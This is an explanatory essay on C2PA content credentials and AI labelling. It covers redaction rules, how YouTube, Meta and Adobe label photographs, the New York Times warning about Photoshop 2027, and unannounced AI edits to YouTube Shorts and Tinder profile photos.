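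The program that makes a later manifest carries out the redaction. A manifest cannot redact its own assertions, as the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Redaction* explains, but a later manifest can redact those in any earlier one in the chain. The designer's program could therefore remove the location from the camera manifest, even though the photographer's program had signed a manifest in between. The redaction rules in version 2.3, which C2PA published in January 2026, don't require the original signer's consent. C2PA has since moved to version 2.4.

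Programs may not redact two kinds of assertion: the list of actions, which C2PA considers essential to understanding a file's history, and the hash that ties the manifest to the picture. The list of actions includes the source types and the rectangle around the missing tree, so these are protected too. Programs may redact the location, camera details and thumbnails. The Content Authenticity Initiative's list of protected assertions also omits the new AI disclosure, so a program could apparently redact the model's name but would have to keep the entry recording that someone used AI.

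To redact an assertion, a program either deletes it or replaces its contents with zeros, and must list the assertion's address in the new claim. The address includes the type of assertion, so a reader can tell that someone removed metadata, for example, but not what the metadata contained. The camera's signature remains valid because it covers the list of hashes, not the assertions themselves. The program doesn't have to explain the removal, but C2PA strongly recommends adding an action called *c2pa.redacted*. The Content Authenticity Initiative's software has standard reasons to go with this action, including personal information, invalid data, trade secrets and government confidentiality.

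The protection for actions doesn't cover ingredient assertions, which link one manifest to an earlier one. If the designer's program redacts the link between the crop manifest and the camera manifest, and nothing else refers to the camera manifest, the program is supposed to remove that manifest too under the rules, along with the entry recording that a camera created the picture. Readers could still see that someone had opened and cropped a file and that someone had later redacted an ingredient. C2PA offers an optional field that programs can use when they shorten a file's history, to preserve the source type of the part they cut.

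Someone who wants to suppress the camera's claim can get around C2PA's redaction rules by deleting the entire record or taking a screenshot. Either method leaves no trace in the new file. The rules therefore mainly constrain people who want to keep a valid record, such as a news agency.

### How products turn the record into words

Few readers will ever look at a manifest, so what they learn depends on how a website or app summarises it.

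YouTube introduced the label "Captured with a camera" in October 2024, as PetaPixel's *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024) reported. It appears in a video's expanded description, under "How this content was made". Creators must film with tools that support C2PA version 2.1 or higher to get it. YouTube's help page has a rule against edits which, taken literally, means that correcting the colours cancels the label just as replacing a face would. This rule is safe because YouTube doesn't have to judge which edits matter, but it means that most professional work will go without the label.

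YouTube also uses the records to find AI content. If valid Content Credentials indicate that AI made an entire video, YouTube discloses this in the description or on the player. Neither rule covers a camera recording with one AI edit, because it is no longer unedited but AI didn't make all of it. YouTube can also carry over other disclosures from Content Credentials, and creators can add their own, but neither rule would automatically produce a disclosure that covers both the camera recording and the AI edit.

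YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* states that creators can't adjust the disclosure on content containing C2PA metadata. This makes it harder to hide AI use, but an honest creator has no obvious remedy if her editing program recorded the wrong source type.

Google's Pixel 10 phones add Content Credentials to every photograph taken with the built-in camera app. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) says that the Pixel 10 phones were the first to do this, and that the app reached the highest security level that C2PA's testing programme then defined.

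The certificate behind a signature eventually expires, so a checker needs proof that the phone signed the picture while the certificate was valid. This proof usually comes from an online service that signs the current time. Someone photographing a flood may have no connection, so Google (2025) built the service into the phone. It uses a protected clock, separate from the one the user can set, that keeps running offline as long as the phone stays on.

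In Google Photos, a user can open a picture's "About" panel and scroll to "How this was made". Google says this summary covers the composition of the media, its edit history and whether anyone used AI. It comes closer than YouTube's label to stating both facts about an altered photograph, but the user has to look for it.

Apple appears to be developing a way to verify photographs outside C2PA, according to 9to5Mac. Code in a test version of iOS 27 referred to a feature called Apple Reference Image. 9to5Mac reported that a person who took a photograph with the feature switched on could upload it to an Apple server to have it verified as genuine. PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27* gave more detail from the fifth beta. The phone would send the raw image to Apple's protected cloud system for checking, but Apple itself would receive only sensor data, a hash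 and the result. Apple had not confirmed the feature at that stage and could still have changed or dropped it. Readers would have to rely on Apple to verify a picture, whereas anyone with suitable software can check a C2PA signature.

Adobe's "created without generative AI" tag is a negative claim, which is harder to support than a claim about capture. Manifests can support it only if they form an unbroken record from the capture, or from a blank canvas, to the final export, and if every program used correctly records any use of its generative tools. A single unsigned edit leaves a gap in which someone could have used AI. Even a complete record can't rule out that an illustrator copied an AI image by eye.

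For pictures found elsewhere, a reader can upload the file to the Content Authenticity Initiative's free checking site, but few people will do so for a picture in the news. Google announced checks for Chrome and Search in 2026, which could save readers that step. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) encourages publishers to add a "Cr" icon that opens a picture's record, and to explain the icon in plain language because most people won't recognise it.

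### What a valid or missing record proves

The checking site distinguishes "Valid" from "Trusted". "Valid" means that nobody has tampered with the picture or its record since it was signed, but the signer may not be on C2PA's list of trusted signers. "Trusted" means that the signer is on the list. The difference matters because a forger can generate her own keys, falsely write *digitalCapture* in a manifest for an AI image and add a signature that verifies.

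A trusted signature doesn't prove that the scene was real. A camera could put a valid signature on a picture of a staged scene, or of an AI image on a screen, the loophole that YouTube admits in its own label. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI-generated visual evidence, concludes that valid credentials can document how a file was made but don't verify that the event in it happened. For decisions with serious consequences, the review recommends confirming the event through an independent channel as well.

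The record also doesn't prove that a human was present. The camera signs the photograph automatically, and a timer, a drone or a doorbell camera could produce the same *digitalCapture* entry as a photographer. "Captured with a camera" therefore describes the record more accurately than "taken by a human", which requires someone to vouch for the photographer, such as the news site that sent her.

The record may also omit processing inside the camera. The camera hashes the finished file, after its software has merged exposures and reduced noise, so readers depend on the manufacturer to disclose any content the software generated.

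People disagree about how much weight a record deserves. C2PA's explainer lists photojournalism and court evidence among the needs that motivate the standard. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), which summarises a technical study of the specifications, calls C2PA promising but advises against relying on it yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. These positions are compatible if an editor treats the record as one piece of evidence, to compare with the photographer's account and other pictures of the same scene, but they conflict if a platform turns the record into a badge that readers take as conclusive.

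A missing record proves even less, because the photographer may have used an older camera or a platform may have stripped the metadata. C2PA's product testing programme began in June 2025, and by 14 May 2026 only 54 products from 31 companies had passed, although others support the standard without having taken the test. The C2PA deployment guidance advises treating content with missing or invalid credentials cautiously, while the C2PA explainer warns against judging whether a picture is trustworthy purely by whether it has them. The explainer's advice is better for now, since a reader who distrusted every photograph without a record would reject most genuine ones.

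Even an accurate record can help someone discredit a real event. A person who wanted readers to doubt the flood could open the photograph in a program that supports C2PA, use AI to remove one dust spot, and export it. The new manifest would correctly record a generative edit. Any site that reduced that entry to a plain AI label would make the flood itself look invented.

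## Labels set off by minor edits: Meta's "Made with AI" and Photoshop 2027

Real photographs can get an AI label without anyone trying to discredit them. In 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, labeled camera photographs "Made with AI" after edits as small as removing a speck of dust. In November 2026 the New York Times told its freelance photographers to avoid the newest version of Adobe Photoshop, partly because the program's metadata could mark their pictures as AI-generated.

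### What set off "Made with AI"

Meta began using the "Made with AI" label for synthetic content on its platforms in May 2024, according to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, which summarises a case study Meta submitted to the non-profit. Meta told photographers little about how it chose which pictures to label, mentioning only "industry-standard indicators".

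PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* describes how, in June 2024, reporters at the photography news site edited pictures with different tools and uploaded them to Instagram. One picture was a 35mm film photograph of a beach with a tiny speck in the sky. When the reporter removed the speck with Generative Fill, a Photoshop tool that fills a selected area using Adobe's Firefly image model, Instagram labelled the photograph "Made with AI". Photoshop's Spot Healing Brush or Content-Aware Fill could have produced exactly the same result, and neither triggered the label.

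| What PetaPixel uploaded | Instagram's label |
|---|---|
| Beach photograph after Generative Fill removed a speck | "Made with AI" |
| Photograph after Generative Fill replaced a dog with a kitten | "Made with AI" |
| Temple photograph after Generative Expand extended it past its edges | "Made with AI" |
| Photographs after Generative Remove took out some leaves and a lamppost | None |
| Photographs after Sky Replacement, Neural Filters, AI noise reduction or Super Resolution | None |
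| Whole pictures from DALL-E, Firefly or Meta's own generator | "Made with AI" |
| Whole picture from the online version of Stable Diffusion | None |
| Screenshot of a picture from Meta's generator | None |

The metadata explains much of this pattern. Generative Fill wrote a C2PA record that named Firefly. Generative Remove, then an early-access tool in Adobe's Lightroom and Camera Raw, also used Firefly but left only the word "firefly" in a field describing how the program had filled the retouched area. PetaPixel concluded that Meta was probably just reading metadata. The screenshot supports this, since Instagram didn't label it even though Meta's own AI watermark was still visible.

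How many of these results were mistakes depends on what the label should mean. If it means AI made the whole picture, Instagram wrongly labelled the speck, the kitten and the temple, and missed the Stable Diffusion picture and the screenshot. If it means someone used generative AI at all, those three labels were right, but Instagram also missed the leaves and the lamppost. If it should mark only pictures that could mislead viewers, Instagram labelled a harmless repair and left a replaced sky unlabelled. No single meaning fits all the results, because Instagram based its labels on what each program wrote in the file.

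### Adobe's reply and Meta's changes

Andy Parsons, who led the Content Authenticity Initiative at Adobe, argued in a statement to PetaPixel that platforms should label a picture as made with or generated by AI only if it is wholly AI-generated. People would then easily understand that they were looking at something "entirely fake". For pictures that were only edited with AI, he wanted viewers to be able to open the full Content Credentials instead. He pointed out that millions of people now use AI for the same aesthetic improvements they used to make without it.

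Parsons's rule would have kept the AI label off the beach photograph. It also suits Adobe, which sells the editing tools. The rule's weakness is the word "wholly". PetaPixel's test put an invented kitten into a photograph of a real desk. Because the desk was real, the picture would get no visible AI label, and viewers would have to open the record to learn that the kitten wasn't there. A forger could also avoid the label by generating nearly everything in a news picture and keeping one real face.

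Meta says it found its "Made with AI" label on content with only minor AI edits, which surprised many of the people who had posted it. It changed the wording to "AI info" to give more context and to cover content either made or edited with AI tools. *Your AI Policy Ends Where the Auto Setting Begins* (Brinsa, 2026), an article on a consultancy's website, dates the change to July 2024.

"AI info" is true of the beach photograph, since it doesn't claim that AI made the picture. It would be equally true of an AI-generated picture of a beach, so a reader can't tell from the label which one she is looking at.

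In September 2024 Meta moved the label into the post's menu for content it detected as AI-edited, but kept it visible on content it detected as AI-generated. This is close to what Parsons had asked for, and it has the same weakness. The label no longer casts doubt on the beach photograph, but the kitten's label is in the menu too. The change makes fewer real photographs look invented, but it also makes readers less likely to find out when part of a real photograph was invented.

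The change also relies on Meta correctly distinguishing edited photographs from generated ones. According to Brinsa, a professional photographer complained in November 2026 that Instagram had begun putting AI labels on his clients' photos. He wrote that he had worked directly from his camera's files, but that Photoshop 2026 displayed a message on export about the use of an AI-generated image. His account alone can't establish whether Photoshop was wrong or a generated element had got into his files without his noticing. If he was right, this error is worse than the one over the beach photograph, where AI had at least been used.

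Other platforms treat the same kind of record differently. LinkedIn says it shows an icon on any image with Content Credentials. When Brinsa posted a photograph he had exported from Photoshop with an AI record, the icon appeared in the draft but disappeared once he published it. A picture he had generated entirely with Firefly kept its icon. A photographer therefore can't predict from the file alone what her readers will see.

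### What Adobe's programs now record

In August 2026 Adobe began attaching C2PA metadata across its apps whenever someone uses what it calls a qualifying generative AI tool. Adobe attributes this to new transparency laws, including California's and the EU's, and tells customers that they cannot disable the metadata for qualifying content. According to the company's list of frequently asked questions, the record may include:

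- the app and the AI model
- whether AI generated the whole content or modified it
- the date and time when someone used the AI
- a unique identifier for the content.

Adobe doesn't automatically add a visible label. It leaves each platform to decide whether to show the information to users, and how.

The list doesn't include where in the picture the AI worked, how large an area it changed, or what it added or removed. The C2PA standard can record all of this, as in the example of the removed tree. Without these details, even a careful platform can't distinguish the speck from the kitten, because both records would show only that AI modified a photograph.

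Photoshop also has a setting, called Content Credentials, that records a picture's editing history. The user must switch it on, according to *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community. The AI record is compulsory either way, so a photographer who leaves the setting off sends out a file that discloses the use of AI but omits the ordinary crops and colour corrections that might put that use in context.

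On Adobe's forum, a Lightroom user complained that photos he had edited with Generative Remove were exported with an AI label even though he had switched off Content Credentials. A forum moderator replied that this was by design and suggested the non-generative Heal tool for minor retouching. In 2024, Generative Remove left no C2PA record. Adobe told PetaPixel at the time that it would attach one when the tool became generally available, and it now does.

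The best-documented trigger in Photoshop 2027 is Generative Fill. Brinsa used it on a picture and exported JPEG, PNG and WebP files. All of them contained the AI record, even though he had set both credential options in his preferences to "None". A BMP file did not, because that format has nowhere to store it. Photoshop warned him about the record only at export, after he had made the edit.

The evidence about simpler retouching is weaker. Barlark's *Adobe Added So Much AI That The New York Times Told Photographers* (2026), an article written by an AI model, credits the site DIY Photography with verifying that basic blemish retouching in Photoshop 2027 triggers the tag. The article doesn't name the tool, and Photoshop has several that can cover a blemish. If Adobe's description is accurate, a tool that uses a generative model should trigger the record, but a purely conventional healing brush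 shouldn't.

Users disagree about whether Photoshop 2026 always adds the record after someone uses a generative tool. One expert wrote on Adobe's forum that it does so on export, even if the user has deleted the AI content. Another user reported that version 27.8 let him decline the record after he used Generative Remove. If the expert is right, a photographer could try Generative Fill, delete the result, and deliver a picture in which every pixel came from her camera, but with a record that AI had modified it.

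### The New York Times instruction

Meaghan Looram, who directs photography at the New York Times, and Josh Haner, a deputy in her department, sent the email. It told contributing photographers to avoid Photoshop 2027 (version 28.0.0 and all later updates) on Times assignments for now. Slashdot's *NYT Warns Photographers Not To Update Photoshop Over AI Features* (2026) quotes the email as saying that the program's features use AI "in ways that may not be apparent to users" and that this "can result in metadata identifying photographs as AI-generated". The email named no particular feature. Brinsa calls the instruction a precaution, since nobody had pointed to a Times photograph that the software had altered or mislabelled.

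These reasons involve two different problems. A photographer might unknowingly add generated content to a news picture, which would then break the paper's rules whatever its label. In May 2026 the paper had emailed freelancers a reminder not to submit material with content "generated, modified or enhanced" by generative AI, according to Arab News' *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents*. Dupré's *New York Times Issues Stern Warning to Its Freelance Writers* says the email covered pictures as well as writing. Read literally, the rule forbids removing even a dust spot with Generative Fill, so metadata that revealed such an edit would correctly show a breach.

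The other problem is that an AI label may make readers stop believing a picture that shows exactly what happened. The Verge, the technology site that reported the email along with PetaPixel on 24 November, stressed this danger and described the metadata as "a blunt way of describing what happened in post-production". The newspaper's spokesman, Graham James, put more weight on hidden AI use. He told PetaPixel that some functions use generative AI in ways that might not be obvious to users (Cavling, 2026, *Världens mäktigaste tidning säger nej till nya Photoshop*, in Swedish).

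A photographer could use generative AI unknowingly through Photoshop's Remove tool. Since October 2024 it has had three modes: generative AI on, generative AI off, and Auto, in which the software selects one or the other for each area. Someone who brushes over a speck in Auto mode therefore doesn't decide whether generative AI is used to replace it. In version 28.0, Adobe upgraded the tool to detect an object's shadows and reflections and remove them with the object. The Times didn't mention this tool, and Brinsa doesn't suggest that it prompted the email.

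Secchi (2026), a photographer, writes in *The New York Times tells photographers to avoid Photoshop 2027* that a picture editor should be able to ask him what he changed and get a straight answer. He finds it hard to give one when the software has made a decision for him without his knowledge.

Brinsa argues that the Times was right to ban a version of Photoshop rather than its generative functions, because a photographer on a deadline can check a version number in five seconds without knowing how any tool works. This is a good argument for a simple rule, but the older version offers less protection than it seems to. The Times still allows Photoshop 2026, which is version 27, and the Remove tool's Auto mode arrived earlier, in version 26.0. Adobe also began attaching the compulsory metadata about three months before the email. *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction*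 warns that generative tools in the 2026 version may write it too, and the photographer with the mislabelled client photos was using that version.

Contributors who follow the instruction therefore avoid the generative features introduced in version 28.0, but they still have to keep the older ones switched off. They also need to watch Adobe's installer, which by default deletes the previous version of Photoshop when it installs a new one.

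Not everyone is clear about which tools trigger the compulsory metadata. The Verge wrote that some older options, such as automated selection, may now be considered part of Adobe's AI suite. Adobe limits the metadata to generative tools and excludes what it calls traditional AI-powered features. Adobe's account is probably the better guide to what should trigger the metadata, since selecting a face doesn't generate any part of it. But the distinction doesn't help much if users can't tell which kind of AI a tool uses. Adobe hadn't answered questions from The Verge or PetaPixel when they published.

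The newspaper still supports provenance records in general, according to PetaPixel. It was a founding member of the Content Authenticity Initiative, with Adobe and Twitter, and in 2021 its research team built a prototype that traced a news photograph from the camera through Photoshop to publication.

### One description for very different edits

To see what Meta's label and Adobe's record have in common, suppose five people each post a picture of the flooded street to Instagram. The table is correct if Adobe's apps write the record as described and Meta relies only on that record and reads it correctly.

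| Picture of the flood | Adobe's compulsory record | Meta's label in May 2024 | Meta's label after September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph, dust spot removed with Generative Fill | AI modified it | "Made with AI" | "AI info" in the menu |
| Photograph, shop front invented with Generative Fill | AI modified it | "Made with AI" | "AI info" in the menu |
| Whole scene generated with Firefly | AI generated it | "Made with AI" | "AI info" in view |
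| Photograph, dust spot removed with the clone tool | None | None | None |
| Photograph, stormy sky pasted in by hand | None | None | None |

The entries for the dust spot and the shop front are the same in every column, although only the shop front edit could mislead a reader about the street. Meta's 2024 label also grouped both photographs with a picture of a flood that never happened, so it lost the one distinction Adobe's record does make, between modifying an image and generating one. Meta couldn't have shown the size or purpose of an edit by rewording the label, because Adobe's record doesn't include them. The last two rows show that an editor can avoid the label by not using generative tools, but that doesn't make the picture more accurate.

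A hypothetical example shows the trade-off in Meta's two designs. Suppose 1,000 pictures include 50 that AI generated and 150 photographs with a generative edit. Of those edits, 140 are harmless repairs and 10 invent something important. A single "Made with AI" label would appear on 200 pictures, of which 140 (70%) would be honest photographs with a trivial repair. A reader who took the label to mean "invented" would usually be wrong. If generative tools became the normal way to remove dust and the number of harmless repairs grew to 540, the share would rise to 90%.

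Moving the notice for edited pictures into a menu leaves 50 visible labels, all of them on generated pictures. But the 10 photographs with important invented content now have no visible label, just like the honest ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm those 10 do. To label them without also labeling the other 140, Meta would need to know what each edit changed.

### The case for a record that users can't switch off

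If people could switch off the AI record, those with the most to hide would do so first. The hotel that turned its car park into a beach would have no reason to keep the record, while a conscientious photographer might keep hers and be the only one to get an AI label. Letting users decide which edits are too small to record would also create a conflict of interest, because they would be judging their own edits.

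A compulsory record also helps newsrooms. If a photographer doesn't know whether the Remove tool used generative AI, her picture editor may be able to find out from the file. The Times could use the metadata it worries about to catch pictures that break its rules before publishing them. An instruction to avoid the new version can't catch those pictures, because it relies on photographers to follow it.

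Compulsory labelling does little to stop a determined deceiver, however. The BMP export in Brinsa's test had no AI metadata, and in 2024 Instagram failed to label a screenshot of a picture made with Meta's own generator. People who aren't trying to hide anything are the most likely to keep the metadata, and a crude label hurts them most.

Mistakes in Adobe's AI record are harder to justify because a photographer can't turn the record off in Adobe's programs, even if she believes it is wrong. If an unexpected label appears on her picture, Adobe refers her to the platform's support pages, but the platform may have based the label only on Adobe's metadata. She needs someone to check whether the claim is true of her picture, and neither company has promised to do that.

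These objections apply less to compulsory recording itself than to labels that don't explain the edit and records that can't be corrected. Adobe could keep its record mandatory but add the edited area and the name of the tool to it, and remove the entry when no generated content remains in the picture. Platforms could then label a picture "photograph, with a small AI repair in the sky" and reserve "AI-generated" for scenes that no camera recorded. This would disclose more than Meta's menu does and cast less doubt on honest pictures.

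Photographers also need to know that an edit is generative before they make it. A warning at export is of little use to someone who has just spent an hour on a picture, but a warning when she selects the tool would let her choose the healing brush instead. In April 2025, a year and a half before the Times email, Palmer (2025), a photojournalist who teaches at the University of Richmond, asked Adobe for a more thorough solution, a "Photoshop Neutral" without AI for professionals who want to edit images and not fabricate them.

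## Pictures that platforms altered after upload: YouTube Shorts and Tinder

A platform may edit a photographer's picture after she uploads it, even if she avoids every generative tool. In 2025 YouTube sharpened and smoothed some people's short videos without telling them. In 2026 the dating app Tinder edited some users' profile photos and told them only after the new versions were live. Both companies presented the altered pictures as the uploader's own.

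### What Rick Beato and Rhett Shull noticed

Rick Beato runs a music channel on YouTube with more than five million subscribers. On 5 August 2025 he posted a clip of his interview with Mike McCready, Pearl Jam's guitarist, to Shorts, YouTube's short-video feature. According to QOSHE's *How YouTube's secret AI edits could bend reality* (2025), which reproduces part of a BBC report, Beato thought his hair looked strange and he almost seemed to be wearing makeup. The difference was so slight that he wondered if he was imagining it.

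Beato asked his friend Rhett Shull, a guitarist with about 750,000 subscribers, to look at the clip. Beato had also posted it on Instagram, so there was another version to compare. NBC News Clone's *YouTube addresses creators' concerns that it secretly used AI*, a rewritten version of an NBC News report, says Shull saw a smudged background and hair that looked unusually sharp in the YouTube version. Shull then found the same effect in his own videos. PetaPixel's *YouTube is Secretly Editing Users’ Videos Without Their Consent* (2025) reported that one of them looked different on the two platforms, with "an oil painting effect" on his face in the YouTube version.

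Other people had noticed earlier. On 27 June a Reddit user posted screenshots of one video at different resolutions and argued that AI was adding and removing details. An artist who calls himself Mr. Bravo runs his videos through a VCR to make them look like 1980s tapes, and he complained that YouTube's processing hid the grain, according to The Atlantic's *YouTube’s Sneaky AI ‘Experiment’* (2025). Noise reduction rarely misleads anyone, but this grain was a deliberate part of his work.

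Shull worried most that his audience would think he was making his videos with AI, or that someone had deepfaked him. He had some reason to expect this. Tubefilter's *YouTube gets caught using “machine learning” to tweak creators’ Shorts* (2025) quotes him as saying that he would have taken an altered Short from the comedy duo Rhett & Link for an AI-generated video if he had come across it while scrolling.

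### YouTube's "traditional machine learning"

That August, YouTube confirmed that it was experimenting on selected Shorts. Its creator liaison, Rene Ritchie, wrote that the company was using "traditional machine learning technology" to remove blur and noise and improve clarity, much as a modern smartphone does when recording. A spokesperson, Allison Toh, told The Atlantic that the enhancements didn't use generative AI. Ritchie later added that "GenAI" typically refers to technologies like transformers and large language models. He also denied that YouTube was upscaling the videos, since their resolution stayed the same.

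Ritchie's definition doesn't work well for pictures. A transformer is a neural network design that engineers use to classify pictures as well as to generate them. StyleGAN, which Nvidia published in 2018, generates convincing human faces but is neither a transformer nor a language model.

Samuel Woolley, who studies disinformation at the University of Pittsburgh, objected that machine learning is a branch of AI, and thought YouTube had chosen the term to obscure this. The Atlantic pointed out that "generative AI" has no strict technical definition. Many video generators use a diffusion model, which learns to turn a very noisy image into a clear one, and the same process can "improve" an existing picture. If YouTube used a diffusion model, that might explain why the Shorts looked AI-generated, but YouTube didn't say which model it used.

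For someone deciding what a video shows, what the technology did to the details matters more than what it is called. If a Short shows a man at a protest with a dark patch on his cheek, a viewer may want to know whether it is a bruise. A simple filter that averages neighbouring pixels could smooth the patch away. A neural network trained to remove blur could turn a vague shadow into a sharp-edged bruise, much as the browser in the flood example produced a false shop front. The filter is certainly not generative, and people could argue about whether the network is, but either could give the viewer the wrong answer. Walton's argument suggests it is more useful to ask whether the detail would look different if the man's cheek had been different.

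By that standard, most of Beato's clip is reliable. The interview took place, and nobody has suggested that YouTube changed what the two men said. But the BBC also reported that ears warped in some of the altered videos. Those videos show the ear's shape incorrectly, whatever kind of software warped it. This hardly matters in an interview about guitars, but it could matter a lot if someone were using the video to identify a suspect.

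YouTube's distinction does affect whether a creator could truthfully use a "no AI" label, since some of these labels rule out only generative AI.

The distinction also matters under YouTube's own rules. YouTube requires creators to disclose when they have used AI to edit or generate realistic content, and may label content that AI has "meaningfully altered". The company could argue that removing noise isn't a meaningful alteration, which seems reasonable for most noise. But YouTube was judging its own edits, and nobody else knew about them until creators complained.

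The comparison with smartphones is weaker. A phone processes a picture before its owner sees it, so she can decide whether she likes the result before posting it. TechRadar's *YouTube admits it’s been enhancing videos behind the scenes with machine learning* (2025) points out that YouTube changed videos that their creators had already approved. Woolley said in the BBC report, reposted in ISPR's *YouTube secretly used AI to edit people’s videos* (2025), that phone owners can decide which features to turn on. They don't always get that choice. Koskie (2025), in *YouTube’s AI editing scandal reveals how reality can be manipulated*, recalls that new iPhones in 2018 automatically smoothed people's skin, which Apple later called a bug. But even those owners could see the smoothed photo before they shared it.

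### Whether the opt-out arrived

When Android Authority's *Notice a weird beauty filter on Shorts?* (2025) covered the experiment on 26 August, creators could not switch the processing off. Ritchie wrote that day that YouTube was working on an opt-out, but he gave no date.

YouTube now lets creators opt out. YouTube's *Video & audio quality enhancements* explains that the company may automatically adjust a video's brightness, colour, clarity, sharpness or resolution, and that creators can prevent this by unticking "Let YouTube enhance visual quality". The box is in the advanced settings of YouTube Studio, where creators manage their channels, and they can reach it only on a computer. It applies to the whole channel but only to future uploads, so Beato couldn't use it to restore his August clip without uploading the clip again.

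One of these enhancements, Super resolution, makes low-resolution videos look as though they were filmed in HD. YouTube announced it in *5 new features to help creators shine on TV screens* and described it as AI-powered. The company was therefore openly upscaling videos with AI within months of denying that it was upscaling Shorts. Manual do Usuário's *How to disable AI “improvements” in YouTube videos* treats the new settings as the official version of what had looked like a test.

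YouTube is more open about super resolution than it was about the experiment. It keeps the original file, labels the feature in the player's settings and lets viewers switch back to the uploaded resolution. It doesn't describe a similar way to watch a video without the added sharpness or colour changes.

It is less clear whether the box covers Shorts. YouTube's instructions don't exclude them, but users in *Youtube now modifies creator videos with AI*, a thread on the Privacy Guides forum, doubted that the box applies to them. This is weak evidence, since the users don't seem to have tested it. A creator could easily miss the setting because YouTube's *Creator updates*, a list of changes from July 2025 to March 2026, has no entry for it.

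### How Tinder's Photo Enhance worked

In March 2026, Tinder announced Photo Enhance, one of several AI features that it said would help people put their "most authentic self forward". Gizmodo's *Tinder’s Solution to Dating App Burnout Is More AI* reported that testing would start within weeks in parts of the US.

According to Tinder, the software looks for technical faults, such as blur or bad lighting, in profile photos that show a face. If it finds any, it edits the photo automatically and checks that the result still looks like the same person. The user receives a notification and can compare the two versions with a slider. An "Enhance" button on the photo lets them restore the original, which Tinder keeps.

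The company had already edited the photos, although this sounds like an offer. Foley reported that users learned of the edit only after the new photos were live, and that there appeared to be no way to opt out beforehand. Jeni Rubin found the notification when she opened the app after a month away, so other people may have seen the edited photo before she did. "Those are not my teeth," she said in an interview quoted in Global Dating Insights' *Tinder Pauses AI Photo Enhancement Feature After Consent Issues*.

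Some users did not notice a notification. In *Tinder Is Using AI to Quietly ‘Fix’ Your Photos*, a writer for the Australian magazine Star Observer describes finding a profile photo with waxy skin and a strangely swollen eyelid, above an "Enhanced" button that was already switched on. The writer did not remember using AI, and would have assumed that anyone else with such a photo was a catfish, someone who attracts matches with a false identity. Other users said the tool had added teeth to closed-mouth smiles, lightened their skin, removed freckles or changed their hairlines.

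### Tinder's description and the reported results

Tinder says it didn't design the tool to apply cosmetic effects, change facial features or alter the appearance of skin tone, but users reported all three. Both accounts could be true, because Tinder was describing only what it intended.

Global Dating Insights offers a plausible explanation for the teeth. AI image tools typically generate a new version of the whole photo, while a conventional editor adjusts the existing one. If a mouth in the original is only a few blurred pixels wide, the model has to generate the missing detail to make it sharp, and may well add a smile with teeth. Skin may become lighter without any made-up detail, because brightening a badly lit photo brightens the face too. Tinder's promise to improve the lighting can therefore conflict with its promise to leave skin tone alone.

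The likeness check doesn't seem to have caught these changes. Tinder doesn't explain how the check works, but if it resembles ordinary face recognition, it was a poor choice for this job. Face recognition has to work despite changes in lighting and expression, so it should match a woman with her mouth closed to the same woman grinning, and it could approve a photo that she finds uncanny.

Tinder defended the rollout by citing internal tests in which more than 90% of users who received an enhanced photo kept it and fewer than 0.5% flagged it as inaccurate. But the new photo stayed in place unless the user changed it, so users who never noticed the edit were presumably counted as having kept it. The Star Observer's writer would have been in that group until discovering the edit. The share of users who compared the two versions and chose the new one would be better evidence.

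The complaints are also limited as evidence, because people with a bad result are more likely to post about it. Tinder says the tool affected only a small number of users. Nobody outside the company appears to have counted how many photos came back with altered features.

Around the end of July 2026 Tinder paused Photo Enhance in 13 US states while it reviewed the automatic edits and worked on its safeguards. It's unclear whether the pause extended to Australia.

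### Other uninvited edits

Koskie recounts that in 2021 TikTok automatically put a beauty filter on some Android users' posts. Foley describes how Uber Eats added fake pictures to restaurants' menus in 2023 and showed one New York pizzeria's margheritas as pastry tarts. Some Amazon sellers complain that AI-generated images have appeared automatically in their listings, and one said the images didn't show what the products really looked like. A customer who relies on such a picture may buy the wrong thing and then blame the seller.

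Reddit handled this somewhat better. When a game developer uploaded real screenshots for an advertising campaign there, Reddit used them to generate fake ones without asking. The developer saw the fakes before any could run and was able to leave them out, but feared that one careless click would add them to the campaign.

Foley suspects a commercial motive. People with blurry photos get fewer matches and may stop using Tinder. Advertisers with more pictures to rotate may get more clicks, which Reddit charges for. If so, the platform gains when an edit makes a picture more attractive, even if it also makes the picture less accurate.

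### Consent and notice compared

| | YouTube Shorts experiment, 2025 | YouTube's later enhancements | Tinder Photo Enhance, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Not requested | Assumed unless the creator opts out | Not requested before the edit |
| Notice to the uploader | None before the complaints | A help page and a setting | A notification, after the photo was live |
| Notice to other viewers | None | A label in the player's settings, for Super resolution only | None that Tinder describes |
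| Access to the original | Viewers had to find a copy elsewhere | Viewers can select the original resolution | The uploader can restore it, but other users can't see it |
| Default setting | On, with no way to switch it off | On, with an opt-out for future uploads | On, with an undo button |

Tinder treated uploaders better than YouTube did in its Shorts experiment, because Tinder told them about the edit and let them reverse it. Neither company did much for viewers.

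Rubin's consent to the new teeth wouldn't have solved that problem, because her matches would still have seen teeth that weren't hers. A notice alone would have told them the truth but left her with a photo she hadn't chosen. A platform therefore needs both the uploader's agreement and a visible notice, at least when an edit changes something viewers care about.

### A true label on a picture that the platform changed

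Suppose Shull had written "filmed by a human, no AI" under one of his Shorts. That would have been true when he uploaded it. After YouTube processed the video, "filmed by a human" would still have been true, but "no AI" would have depended on the definition of AI. The oddly smooth face would also have made viewers doubt the whole label. They would probably have blamed Shull, because his name was on the video and nothing on the screen mentioned YouTube's edit.

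On Tinder the mistake could be more personal. If a woman writes "no filters" in her profile and the app changes her teeth in the photos, she will seem to have lied when she meets her date, who has no reason to suspect the app.

Uploaders can't correct a label if they don't know that it has become doubtful, and checking their own posts may not help. The Atlantic couldn't establish whether YouTube showed the altered Shorts to everyone or only to some users, so a creator might have seen a different version from her audience. Only the platform could know which pictures its software had changed, so it had the strongest duty to tell people.

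A bare AI label would suggest that the uploader had used AI herself. The platform could instead leave her words unchanged and add a sentence in its own name, such as "YouTube sharpened this video after upload", with a link to the original. Tinder could show its "Enhanced" mark to people deciding whether to meet someone, as well as to the photo's owner.

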